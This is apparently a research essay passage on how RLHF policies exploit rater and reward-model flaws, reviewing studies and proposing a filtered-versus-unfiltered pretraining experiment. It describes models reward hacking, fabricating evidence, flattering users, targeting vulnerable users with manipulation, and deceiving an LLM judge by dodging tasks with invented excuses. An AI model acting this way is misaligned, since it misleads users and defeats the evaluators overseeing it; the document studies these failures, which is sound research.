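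A filter might even shift exploitation towards fabrication, much as policies in the maths experiment moved to another exploit when one was blocked. It could instead reduce fabrication, since a filtered policy may be worse at judging which lies will sound convincing. That skill could matter a great deal against a sceptical juror, though it matters little against one instructed to believe everything.

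*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which understanding the listener should matter more. Each simulated listener has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a threat to its identity or a dislike of pressure, so an approach that suits one listener may fail with another. A 4-billion-parameter policy, rewarded partly for changes in the listener's attitude after each turn, won full agreement in 52.5% of test conversations, compared with 25.8% for the best untrained model. The trained policy asked about the listener's concerns in roughly 80% of its opening messages.

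A filtered policy might learn this more slowly, but the prompt would give it some help by advising every policy to ask about concerns first and to change approach when an argument fails. Liu and colleagues also don't report how many claims were fabricated. The policy regularly cited figures and precedents, so invention may have helped there too.

Evidence from real people partly supports the idea that persuasion needs little psychology. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK discuss politics with language models. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 2.29 percentage points more than just telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the person added only 0.43 points, and some psychological strategies did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Using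 a reward model to pick the most persuasive of several replies made open-weight models more persuasive but less accurate.

However, telling a model to use fabricated information did not significantly increase persuasion. Across the experiments, the number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy was a by-product of making more claims. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of what heavy fabrication would do.

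The two sets of results may be compatible. A model discussing politics can cite a huge number of true facts, while the prosecutor has only a short list and soon runs out. If persuasion depends on supplying more evidence, fabrication should help most when the real evidence has run out and the listener can't check. Experimenters could test this by giving the same policy longer and shorter lists of facts for the same trial.

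## How far synthetic flaws stand in for human errors

The simulated juror believed invented evidence because it was prompted to, whereas human raters accept wrong answers because they are short of time, because a confident tone reassures them, or for reasons they couldn't name. We can learn about persuasion filtering from planted biases only if policies learn to exploit them in roughly the same way as they would exploit human errors.

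### People who judged worse after feedback training

Wen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about real raters. After RLHF, raters approved more of the model's answers and made more mistakes when checking them.

| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passage questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
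| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, people ended up less accurate than a coin toss, even though they could see the passage and earned twice as much for a correct verdict. With 250 questions, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain this result. People also became more confident in their wrong verdicts.

The programming experiment is the most relevant to planted biases because its training reward was a synthetic flaw. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, and the tests were simple. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest official tests, and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the correlation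 between different people's verdicts (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

Training on this imitation of a human habit produced a policy that misled real people, whose rate of accepting wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The policy learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones, were less readable, and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. None of this required knowledge of persuasion, so a persuasion filter would probably have made little difference.

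Methods for detecting planted flaws may not work as well on unplanned ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had scored 0.993, where 0.5 is chance, at recognising a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the unplanned flaw Wen and colleagues studied. The planted flaw was in the policy, not the rater, so the comparison with planted rater biases is loose.

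Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, similar to the thumbs-up ratings that chat products collect. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else appropriately. If a model manipulated all of the vulnerable users and nobody else, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two cases. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what a policy can learn from gameable feedback, but not whether real people would judge worse.

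### Errors that reward models add

A reward model's errors can come from the people whose choices it learned from or from how it generalises those choices. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared these two sources in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used a language model to rewrite answers with more length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user, changing one feature at a time. They then had it rewrite each result without the extra feature, so that both answers in a pair carried similar traces of rewriting.

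For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. Preference models (reward models and LLM judges) disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with about 50% for random choices. Each pair isolated one feature, so this figure doesn't describe ordinary comparisons, in which one answer is often clearly better.

Reward models and people both liked lists and disagreed on only about 15% of those answer pairs, but they disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. LLM judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

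Some of these errors may have started as slight preferences in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have learned a much stronger preference from this small imbalance. A bias planted in an LLM judge may therefore resemble a reward model's errors more closely than a person's.

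*One Bias After Another* reports how five reward models, four of them recent, handled several such features. The older model gave longer answers higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Expressions of doubt also lowered scores, and the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with one. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user on 23.7% to 63.3% of the questions they otherwise got right.

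Researchers already suspected most of those biases. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for unknown ones in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model. A language model proposed features that seemed more common in high-scoring answers, and other models rewrote answers to add or remove each feature. The search kept and varied the features that raised the reward but reduced an LLM judge's preference for the answer.

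Of the 17 final candidates, 10 held up on new prompts. One was putting three spaces between words. The search found it largely by accident, after a typing error in one answer led to tests of spelling mistakes, then doubled words, then extra spaces. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also tested answers to questions about events that had never happened. Adding invented details raised the reward, although the LLM judge preferred the invented version only 15.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models with this bias may have helped to make answers more convincing in the study by Wen and colleagues. However, an LLM judge stood in for people throughout, so the search, strictly speaking, found disagreement between two models.

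### From a slight tilt to a sycophantic policy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when raters' choices make a policy more sycophantic. Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and pairs of answers in which one agrees and the other corrects the user. Let P be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer in a given pair. They measure the raters' bias as

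B = average of log( P / (1 − P) )

If the reward model can match the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers receive a higher average reward whenever B is above zero. B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth, where the falsehood is obvious. The log odds are 0.20 and −2.94, so their average, B, is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, and the reward model would favour correction on average.

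Training then amplifies any tilt in the reward. In the ideal solution to the usual RLHF objective, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(sr), where *r* is its reward and *s* measures how strongly training pursues reward over staying close to the starting policy. If all agreeing answers earn *g* more than all corrections,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(sg)

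With sg = 1, a policy that initially agreed 20% of the time would end at 40%, and one that agreed 1% of the time would end at 2.7%. With sg = 6, they would end at 99% and 80%. Under this formula, a persuasion filter that made a habit rarer at the start would also lower its final rate, but the effect would shrink as training optimized for reward more strongly.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took prompts containing a false belief and sampled 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several sampled answers produced more agreement on those prompts as the number of samples grew, and less on the others.

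They suspect the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. They didn't test this. If they are right, feedback from users may be easier to exploit through agreement than feedback from paid raters who read other people's prompts.

### Five properties compared

The table compares planted biases with the errors of people and of reward models trained on their choices.

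| Property | Planted bias | Human or reward-model error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or variable | Constant: CHERRL's judge adds 0.5 whenever it finds a closing blessing | Variable: an older reward model favours long answers, while several newer ones penalise them |
| Tied to answer quality | Usually not: a blessing earns the same bonus after good or bad advice | Often: a list can make an answer clearer, but reward models may favour lists where they don't help |
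| Dependent on context or the rater's state | Only by design: one simulated juror starts neutral and another starts stubborn | Context: Skywork-V2-8B favours lists in how-to guides but not in general. State: strain might lead raters to favour comforting answers (untested) |
| Raters notice and adapt | No: the judge pays for self-praise at step 500 just as it did at step 1 | Sometimes: OpenAI's researchers noticed the robot's camera trick and changed the scene |
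| Exploitation takes knowledge of people | Often not: ending with "feel free" takes none | Sometimes: a convincing false argument probably takes some, but passing two easy tests takes none |

A policy can learn to exploit a bias that its raters don't have. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy to respond to certain prompts with either good answers that contained the word "AI" or poor ones that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by quality. In pairs with similar content, it chose the answer without the word 79.4% of the time, but a reward model trained on its rankings gave the answer with the word a higher score in 76.9% of such pairs. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing the word had risen from 19.4% to nearly 100%.

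Hahm and colleagues also had people judge the policy's answers. Only the preferred answer contained the word in 36.05% of cases, compared with 1.31% where only the rejected one did. The survey alone doesn't show why people chose as they did, but the built-in difference in quality is the obvious reason. When the researchers made both kinds of answer equally good, choosing answers by reward no longer made the word more common.

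Flattery could spread in the same way. If a policy's flattering answers are also its best written, raters will reward the flattery whether or not they like being flattered. A persuasion filter might weaken or strengthen that link. A fixed bonus can't show which, so experimenters should measure how strongly flattery correlates with quality in each policy before training.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that long exposure to distressing material could lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. They have no data from preference raters to support this. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the numbers in their model are illustrative.

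In one of their examples, 20% of comparisons come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The overall share of comparisons favoring that answer rises from 50% to 53%, however many raters there are. This adds log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12 to the reward difference between the two answers. If *s* were 10, the comforting answer's odds would rise by a factor of e^(1.2), or 3.3.

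Experimenters could plant a bias that depends on the rater's state, but its effect would depend on what the policy can see. If a judge added 0.5 to the scores of a random 20% of answers with the feature, using the feature would raise the policy's reward by 0.1 on average, with extra noise. If the prompt revealed the rater's state, the policy could use the feature only when it would raise the score. The models that Williams and Carroll trained learned to do something similar with vulnerable users. Recognizing vulnerable users seems more likely to require knowledge of people than adding a blessing to every answer does, so tests with constant biases could understate a filter's effect.

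Most of the evidence on adaptation to exploited flaws concerns developers. Participants in the study by Wen and colleagues judged finished policies, so their verdicts did not affect training. Developers did respond to length bias, and some of their reward models now have a bias toward short responses.

Experimenters could imitate an alert rater by withdrawing the bonus once the feature appeared in, say, half of the answers. The policy would then need another way to earn extra reward. An unfiltered policy might have a wider range of persuasive techniques, in which case filtering would matter more against raters who adapt.

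### What can and can't be planted

The best reason to use synthetic flaws is that experimenters know what they planted. If they make 2% of simulated users vulnerable, they can check those users separately, whereas with real people they would first have to work out who was vulnerable.

Synthetic raters also save human labour and can give the same judgments in every run. One of the 300-step maths runs by Lyu and colleagues needed 76,800 verdicts, which would take people 3,840 hours at three minutes each, before any repeats. Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of human work just to compare policies before and after training. Simulated users can't be harmed, whereas an experiment that trained a model to manipulate vulnerable people would be hard to justify.

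The common objection that planted biases are artificial is fair if they are meant to represent people, but weaker if they are meant to represent reward models. A reward model can come to prefer three spaces between words without anyone planting that bias, and the preference is as arbitrary as any of the 52 fictional biases in the auditing game.

A more serious problem is that a planted bias has to be easy to state, because a program or an LLM judge must recognise it. It is easier to check for a closing blessing than for a causal fallacy that a reader will miss in three minutes. Errors that are easy to state may also be easier to remove. *One Bias After Another* reports that deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal activity reduced biases about length, doubt and position. The same method didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also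 reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems.

Planted biases are also isolated, while real errors occur together.

### When removing one bias feeds another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how correcting one bias can make a policy rely on another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

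training reward = reward-model score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

λ was 0, 4 or 8, with four runs at each value. With λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens from an answer earns an extra 2.7 points.

| Average result | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
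| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. A developer who checked only those two measures would have concluded that the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues think the policy made up for the lost length by sounding more confident, since reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. But accuracy on the trivia questions fell by 15 percentage points while confidence rose by only 0.04, so pressure to be brief may also have damaged the answers directly.

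They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The same corrected reward can lead to different outcomes depending on which policy trains against it. Telling the outcomes apart requires answers from policies trained with and without the correction, along with measurements of true quality and of the other biases. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with all of this evidence, though some may still have worked.

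A persuasion filter changes the policy instead of the reward, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. But a filtered policy might replace flattery with another exploit, much as policies did in the maths experiment when a program blocked one pattern. Experimenters should therefore measure length, confidence and agreement in both policies' answers, even if they planted only flattery. They should also train both policies without the planted bias, to see which of these traits would have changed anyway.

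### A reference judge that was fooled

Tracking more biases won't help if the reference score is wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller judges to predict its 0-to-9 scores, trained policies against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps, and then had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

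Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Policies trained against them showed the familiar pattern of a rising training reward and, eventually, a falling reference score. Other judges had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and wrote out their reasoning before scoring. Policies trained against these judges received very high reference scores and so appeared to have succeeded.

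The researchers read the answers and found that the policies had learned to deceive the reference judge. The policies avoided the task and made up reasons for doing so. The judge accepted these reasons even though the researchers had already added a rule to its prompt to prevent gaming. The trick also worked on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. A policy built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 beat the baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above much stronger models such as o4-mini.

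A judge trained on the reference judge's reasoning probably also learns its blind spots, and a policy that exploits them raises both judges' scores. The closer imitation may therefore have been the more dangerous one. A rise in the reference score can't prove that answers improved, though a fall is still a useful warning. The usual check on judges, which measures how often they agree with the reference on ordinary answers, didn't reveal the danger because both kinds of judge agreed with it to a similar degree.

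CHERRL's clean score has the same weakness, because its two judges are copies of one model. Using a different model for the reference should help, although the same trick worked on GPT-4.1. OpenAI made both judges that the policy fooled, so a judge from another developer might have done better.

People reading a sample would have seen at once that the answers ignored the task. But in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, people missed errors that an automatic test suite caught. A reference should therefore combine checks that fail in different ways, such as automatic scoring of correctness where the task allows it, judges from several developers, and people reading some of the answers without a tight time limit.

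### Which results carry over to people

Policies probably exploit human errors in basically the same way as planted flaws. If raters consistently favour a feature and the policy sometimes produces it, training should make it more common, whether the raters are people or programs. The programming experiment supports this, since a policy trained only on an imitation of people's checking habits later misled real people.

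The time a policy takes to exploit a planted bias doesn't carry over to human raters. In one CHERRL run, self-praise took 478 steps to spread because of the particular bonus, judge and starting policy. People's preference for self-praise might be weaker, less consistent or dependent on the topic, and any of these would change the onset. The difference in onset between a filtered and an unfiltered policy is more likely to carry over than either onset alone, but only if exploiting the planted bias requires similar knowledge and skill to exploiting the human error.

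That condition matters most when filtering has no effect. If both policies learn equally quickly to write "feel free", the result is almost no evidence about raters who fall for a well-chosen argument. A large effect of filtering could mislead too. An LLM judge biased towards flattery might accept compliments that people would ignore, so a filter that removed them would protect the judge but do little for people.

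How much people like flattery also depends on whom it flatters. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the sycophantic answer only half the time, but they were reading replies to somebody else's opinion. Users may respond more warmly to praise for their own opinions, as Shapira and colleagues suspect. Results from paid raters may therefore understate the effect on users.

Experimenters could run a direct check without having people supply the training reward. They could train both policies against a synthetic rater, save the answers, and ask people to judge them under a time limit without knowing which policy wrote which. The most useful measure would be how often people accept wrong answers from each policy. With 250 wrong answers per policy, the difference would have a standard error of up to 4.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the kind of increase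 that Wen and colleagues found but too large to detect a filter effect of 5 points. Detecting an effect that small would take at least 800 wrong answers per policy, or about 80 hours of judging in total at three minutes per answer.

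## The filtered-versus-unfiltered experiment, worked through

Searches of arXiv found no study that trained a persuasion-filtered policy and an unfiltered one against the same planted bias. The closest is by Wei and colleagues, who fine-tuned some of their prosecutors on clean games before reinforcement learning but did not change pretraining. The design below is therefore a proposal that combines parts already tried in separate experiments. Its numbers are invented unless they come from a named study.

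### Three corpora and four planted biases

Suppose the policies give shopping advice. Each prompt gives a buyer's needs, budget and one worry, then lists several products with plain specifications. A program works out which product fits best, so that part of the reference score doesn't depend on a language model. A clean judge scores the explanation, and a second judge adds a bonus for one planted feature, as in CHERRL.

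The experimenters pretrain policies on three versions of a corpus. The first is unfiltered. They filter the second at the middle of the three filter widths, removing persuasion manuals and writing on the psychology of bias. The third is a placebo, made by removing an equal amount of text unrelated to influence.

The design needs a placebo because removing a large amount of text makes a corpus less varied and gives the remaining subjects a larger share of it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have changed their biology models in ways that standard benchmarks don't detect. The placebo should match the filter in the kind of text removed as well as the amount. If the filter removes how-to guides and academic psychology, the placebo could remove equal amounts of home-repair guides and geology papers.

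The experimenters can keep both training runs the same length by refilling both corpora from one reserve of screened documents. In the last phase of training one model, O'Brien and colleagues similarly replaced the removed documents with others that the keyword search had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text about the same.

| Name | Kind | What earns the bonus |
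|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Persuasion-dependent | Mentioning a much higher price before the price of the recommended product |
| Colour | Arbitrary | Mentioning a colour before the price of the recommended product |
| Suited appeal | Persuasion-dependent | Other buyers' choices if the buyer fears standing out, a deadline if they fear missing out, an expert's approval if they fear choosing badly |
| Set topic | Arbitrary | An example about food, sport or travel, depending on which of those three fears the buyer has |

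Each persuasion-dependent bias is paired with an arbitrary bias of the same form. The anchor and colour biases both require the policy to put something before the price. The suited-appeal and set-topic biases both require it to notice the buyer's fear and pick one of three responses. In each pair, knowledge of people helps the policy find the response only for the persuasion-dependent bias. For example, a policy that has read that people tend to copy each other has a reason to tell a buyer who fears standing out that most people choose this model, but nothing it has read gives it a reason to answer that buyer with an example about food.

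Wang and colleagues also sorted their four biases into two kinds, but by semantic relevance. They classed blessings and self-praise as relevant, and particular words and formats as irrelevant. That division wouldn't work here because adding a blessing takes almost no knowledge of influence, even though a blessing has a meaning.

A twin is a fair control only if policies are about as likely to find it as the persuasive feature it is paired with. The experimenters should therefore try several dozen arbitrary features and keep those that the placebo policies produce about as often as the persuasive features. For a similar purpose, Lyu and colleagues trained a policy only if the contrast they wanted between two patterns held in at least 90% of resamples of the data. They replaced one pair because the contrast held in only 55% to 66% of resamples.

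### The filter's extra effect

Suppose the median onsets, in training steps, come out like this:

| Corpus | Anchor | Colour | Suited appeal | Set topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 80 | 80 | 200 | 200 |
| Placebo | 100 | 100 | 300 | 250 |
| Persuasion-filtered | 150 | 120 | 960 | 250 |

The filtered policies exploit the anchor bias 1.5 times as late as the placebo policies do. But they also exploit the colour bias 1.2 times as late, and text on persuasion can hardly have helped with colours. Something else about the filtered corpus must have slowed them down, perhaps a small loss of general ability. Dividing one ratio by the other removes this shared slowdown:

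extra effect = (filtered ÷ placebo for the persuasion-dependent bias) ÷ (filtered ÷ placebo for its twin)

For anchor, this gives 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25. For suited appeal, it gives (960 ÷ 300) ÷ (250 ÷ 250) = 3.2. The geometric mean is √(1.25 × 3.2) = 2.0, so filtering out text on persuasion doubled the time to onset on average. Statisticians call this an interaction because it measures how much the effect of one factor (the corpus) depends on another (the kind of bias).

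Using the unfiltered policies as the baseline would have overstated the result, giving (960 ÷ 200) ÷ (250 ÷ 200) = 3.84 for suited appeal. In this example, removing any large block of text slows the policy more on suited appeal than on its twin, which can be detected only by comparison with the placebo.

Ratios of step counts suit the question better than differences, because a general handicap in learning probably multiplies the number of steps a policy needs to exploit a bias. A policy that needs a fifth more steps takes about 20 extra on a bias that normally takes 100, and about 200 extra on one that takes 1,000. The experimenters should also report the ratio for each pair separately, because an average of 2.0 would hide that the filter barely mattered for a simple tactic but mattered a great deal for one that depends on working out what the buyer is thinking.

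### Measurements before reinforcement learning

Each policy needs four measurements after its post-training and before it meets the biased judge.

| Measurement | How to take it | What a shortfall in the filtered policies would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | Count the feature in several thousand ordinary answers | Reward has fewer examples to reinforce |
| Ability when instructed | Ask for the feature 300 times and have the biased judge check | Attempts earn the bonus less often |
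| Co-occurrence with good answers | Odds ratio between the feature and a good clean score | The bonus pulls the policy away from good answers |
| General capability | Average clean score on the training prompts | The same prompts are harder, so each exploit may bring a larger gain |

Ability is worth testing in two ways. The experimenters can ask the policy to mention a much higher price first, which shows whether it can carry out anchoring when told how. They can also ask it to make the price seem low without changing any facts, which shows whether it can come up with the tactic itself. A filtered policy might do the first easily and fail at the second. In that case the filter has removed the idea of anchoring but not the skill, and the policy could still learn the tactic from reward if it happened to mention a high price.

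If the policies differ in general capability, the experimenters can train only on prompts where the policies start with similar clean scores. They should also record predicted onsets, based on each policy's exposure, before training begins.

### How a missing habit differs from a missing skill

A simple model shows what to expect if the filter makes attempts rarer or makes them clumsier. Let *x* be the share of answers in which the policy attempts the tactic, *x*₀ that share at the start, and *a* the share of attempts that earn the bonus. If the odds of an attempt grow at a rate that depends on how often attempts pay, then after *t* steps

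x / (1 − x) = [x₀ / (1 − x₀)] × e^(gat)

where *g* is the growth rate when every attempt pays. The share of answers that exploit the bias is *a* times *x*. The table uses g = 0.025 and puts onset at 20% of answers.

| Policy | Attempts at start | Attempts that pay | Onset | Steps from 20% to 40% | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 2% | 100% | 100 | 39 | 100% |
| Filtered, rarer attempts | 0.25% | 100% | 184 | 39 | 100% |
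| Filtered, clumsier attempts | 2% | 50% | 279 | 143 | 50% |

Onset comes late in both filtered cases, so a delay alone can't show whether filtering made attempts rarer or clumsier. The policy with rarer attempts eventually catches up completely, because once it has the habit it is as skilled as the placebo policy. The policy with clumsier attempts gains less from each one, so the tactic spreads slowly, and even when the policy tries it in every answer, it succeeds in only half of them.

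Both predictions have exceptions. A very rare habit may disappear before reward strengthens it, in which case the policy never reaches the same ceiling. A clumsy policy may improve with practice, so its ceiling would keep rising long after it seemed to have levelled off. The delay of 84 steps is also uncertain, because Lyu and colleagues' runs on maths suggest a far longer one.

If no policy exploits a bias, we learn nothing about the filter, because the setup may be unable to produce exploitation. Lyu and colleagues guarded against this with a deliberately bad judge that accepted any answer without a final result in the required format. The policy was exploiting it by step 150, after about 300 accepted answers. If policies here exploited a similarly obvious bonus, such as one for answers under 50 words, that would show the setup can produce exploitation. It wouldn't show that policies can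 find the subtler biases in time, so the placebo runs should still come first.

### Runs that stop too early

If training ended at step 600, the experimenters would not observe the onset at step 960 listed in the table. They would know only that it came after step 600. Statisticians call such an observation censored.

Suppose three filtered runs reach onset at steps 200, 300 and 400, and two others end at step 600 without reaching it. Leaving out those two gives an average onset of 300, and counting them as 600 gives 420. Both averages are too low, because the missing onsets would come after step 600. The median is 400 however late those onsets would be, since three of the five runs had reached onset by then.

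The log-rank test, which is standard in medicine, includes an unfinished run in its comparisons until the run stops. Each time a run reaches onset, the test calculates the probability that the onset would come from a filtered run if the filter had no effect. If ten filtered and five placebo runs had not yet reached onset, that probability is 10/15. The test then adds up the differences between the actual and expected onsets.

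This works only if runs stop for reasons unrelated to the onset. Experimenters can use a fixed limit of 600 steps, but they shouldn't stop a run because its answers have begun to look odd. Another exploit may take over first, for instance if the policy learns to fool the clean judge. Lyu and colleagues dealt with this by treating every other pattern in a run as censored once one pattern had taken over. That is a reasonable way to estimate how fast a pattern spreads when nothing displaces it. But it hides any switch to an unplanted exploit, so the experimenters should count those takeovers separately for each corpus.

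### How many onsets the test needs

The log-rank test gets its power from the number of onsets and not from the number of runs. How many it needs depends on the hazard, the chance that a run which has not yet reached onset does so at the next step. Schoenfeld's formula gives the required number:

D = (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ [ p(1 − p) × (log h)² ]

D is the number of onsets in both groups together, *p* the share of runs in one group, and *h* the ratio of the two hazards. For a two-sided test at 5% significance, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, z₂ is 0.84. With two equal groups and a filter that halves the hazard,

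D = 2.80² ÷ (0.25 × 0.693²) = 7.84 ÷ 0.120 ≈ 65.3

so the experiment needs 66 onsets. Small effects are much more expensive. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models*, on methods for medical trials, applies the formula to a hazard ratio of about 0.85 and arrives at 1,156 events.

The number of runs needed is the number of onsets divided by the share of runs that reach onset. In the main maths experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems (57%) reached onset. If the placebo runs matched that rate and filtering halved the hazard, 35% of the filtered runs would reach onset (1 − √0.43). The average of the two rates is 46%, so 66 onsets would take about 144 runs.

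Those runs would only show that the filter delays exploitation of one kind of bias. The extra effect is harder to measure, because it is the difference between two such comparisons and contains the errors of both. If the extra effect also halves the hazard, each kind of bias needs about 131 onsets, or 262 in all, four times as many as before. An extra effect half that size on the log scale would need sixteen times the original number. *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments* examines drug trials over the same range, from 4 to 16 times the size of an ordinary two-group trial.

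The real delay could be far shorter, because halving the hazard doubles the wait only if the hazard is the same at every step. Exploitation builds on itself, so the hazard probably rises during a run, and halving it then delays onset by less. In Lyu and colleagues' data, the logarithm of the onset step had a standard deviation of 0.38 around their fitted line. If repeated runs of one recipe vary by that much, and the hazard rises as a power of time, halving the hazard would delay onset by only about 23%.

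A doubling of the wait would be a much larger effect and easier to detect. Suppose there are ten runs for each combination of two corpora and two kinds of bias, and every run continues until onset. The extra effect combines four averages of log onsets, so its standard error is 0.38 × √(4/10) = 0.24. A doubling is 0.69 on this scale, almost three standard errors, so 40 runs would probably be enough to detect it. A few pilot runs to measure the scatter for these biases could make hundreds of other runs unnecessary.

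The formula also assumes a constant hazard ratio. A filter that only delays exploitation breaks this assumption, because the filtered policies have a very low hazard at first and later catch up. *An approach to trial design and analysis* describes a combined test for such cases. The test needs about 20% more events than the log-rank test when the ratio is constant, so 66 onsets would become about 80.

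### Why one pretrained model per corpus isn't enough

All these calculations treat the runs as independent tests of the filter, but runs that start from the same pretrained model aren't independent. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses documents in a random order, so two models trained on identical text still differ. If the experimenters pretrain one filtered and one placebo model, any difference between them could come from the filter or from this randomness, and adding reinforcement-learning runs only measures that one difference more precisely.

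Medical researchers know the problem from trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design* (Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues, 2023) criticises a trial of a therapy for depression that had one such group per condition. However many patients it enrolled, the trial could not have separated the effect of the therapy from the effects of other differences between the two groups.

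The random seed used in pretraining can strongly affect what a model learns later, though its effect on exploitation is unknown. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models that differed only in their random seeds. The models learned about the positions of cities from text that never stated the coordinates. Their final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but after fine-tuning on a new geometric task, their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. Fine-tuning seven of the models 14 times each produced a much smaller spread within each model, except in those near the borderline between success and failure.

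Those were tiny models in an artificial world, and nobody trained them against a rater. Larger models may vary less. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. But a benchmark average covers many skills, so random differences between seeds can cancel out. In the same models, an extra training stage improved word-for-word recall of text with two seeds and worsened it with the third. Exploiting one particular bias is also a narrow behaviour, so it may vary between seeds too.

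The design already removes some of the luck. If a pretrained model happens to learn quickly from any reward, it will exploit both twins early, and dividing one onset by the other cancels the advantage. What remains is luck that affects only the persuasion-dependent biases. Let σₘ be the standard deviation of that luck between pretrained models, and σᵣ the scatter between runs of one model. With *m* models per corpus and *n* runs per model for each kind of bias, the extra effect has

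standard error = √[ 2(σₘ² + 2σᵣ²/n) / m ]

If σᵣ is 0.38 and σₘ is 0.3 (an invented value), one model per corpus with 100 runs for each kind of bias gives a standard error of 0.43. An analysis that ignored variation between pretrained models would report 0.08, making the experimenters far too sure of their result. With four models per corpus and four runs per model for each kind of bias, the standard error falls to 0.28, so 64 runs from eight pretrained models would be more informative than 400 runs from two.

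A significance test that treats the models as the units also needs at least about four models per corpus. *Randomised and non-randomised studies*, a guide to public health trials, gives the same minimum for groups of people. If the filter did nothing, every way of splitting the models into two equal groups would be equally likely to produce the observed gap. With three models per corpus, there are 20 possible splits, so even the most extreme result has a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. With four per corpus, there are 70, so the p-value can be as low as 0.03.

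Lyu and colleagues show how much a p-value can depend on whether one counts runs or starting policies. In their main runs and the six that seeded only two patterns, the 18 runs with exploitation started from nine fine-tuned policies. The test of whether exposure predicted the first exploit better than propensity alone gave p = 0.0005 when they counted runs and p = 0.063 when they counted starting policies.

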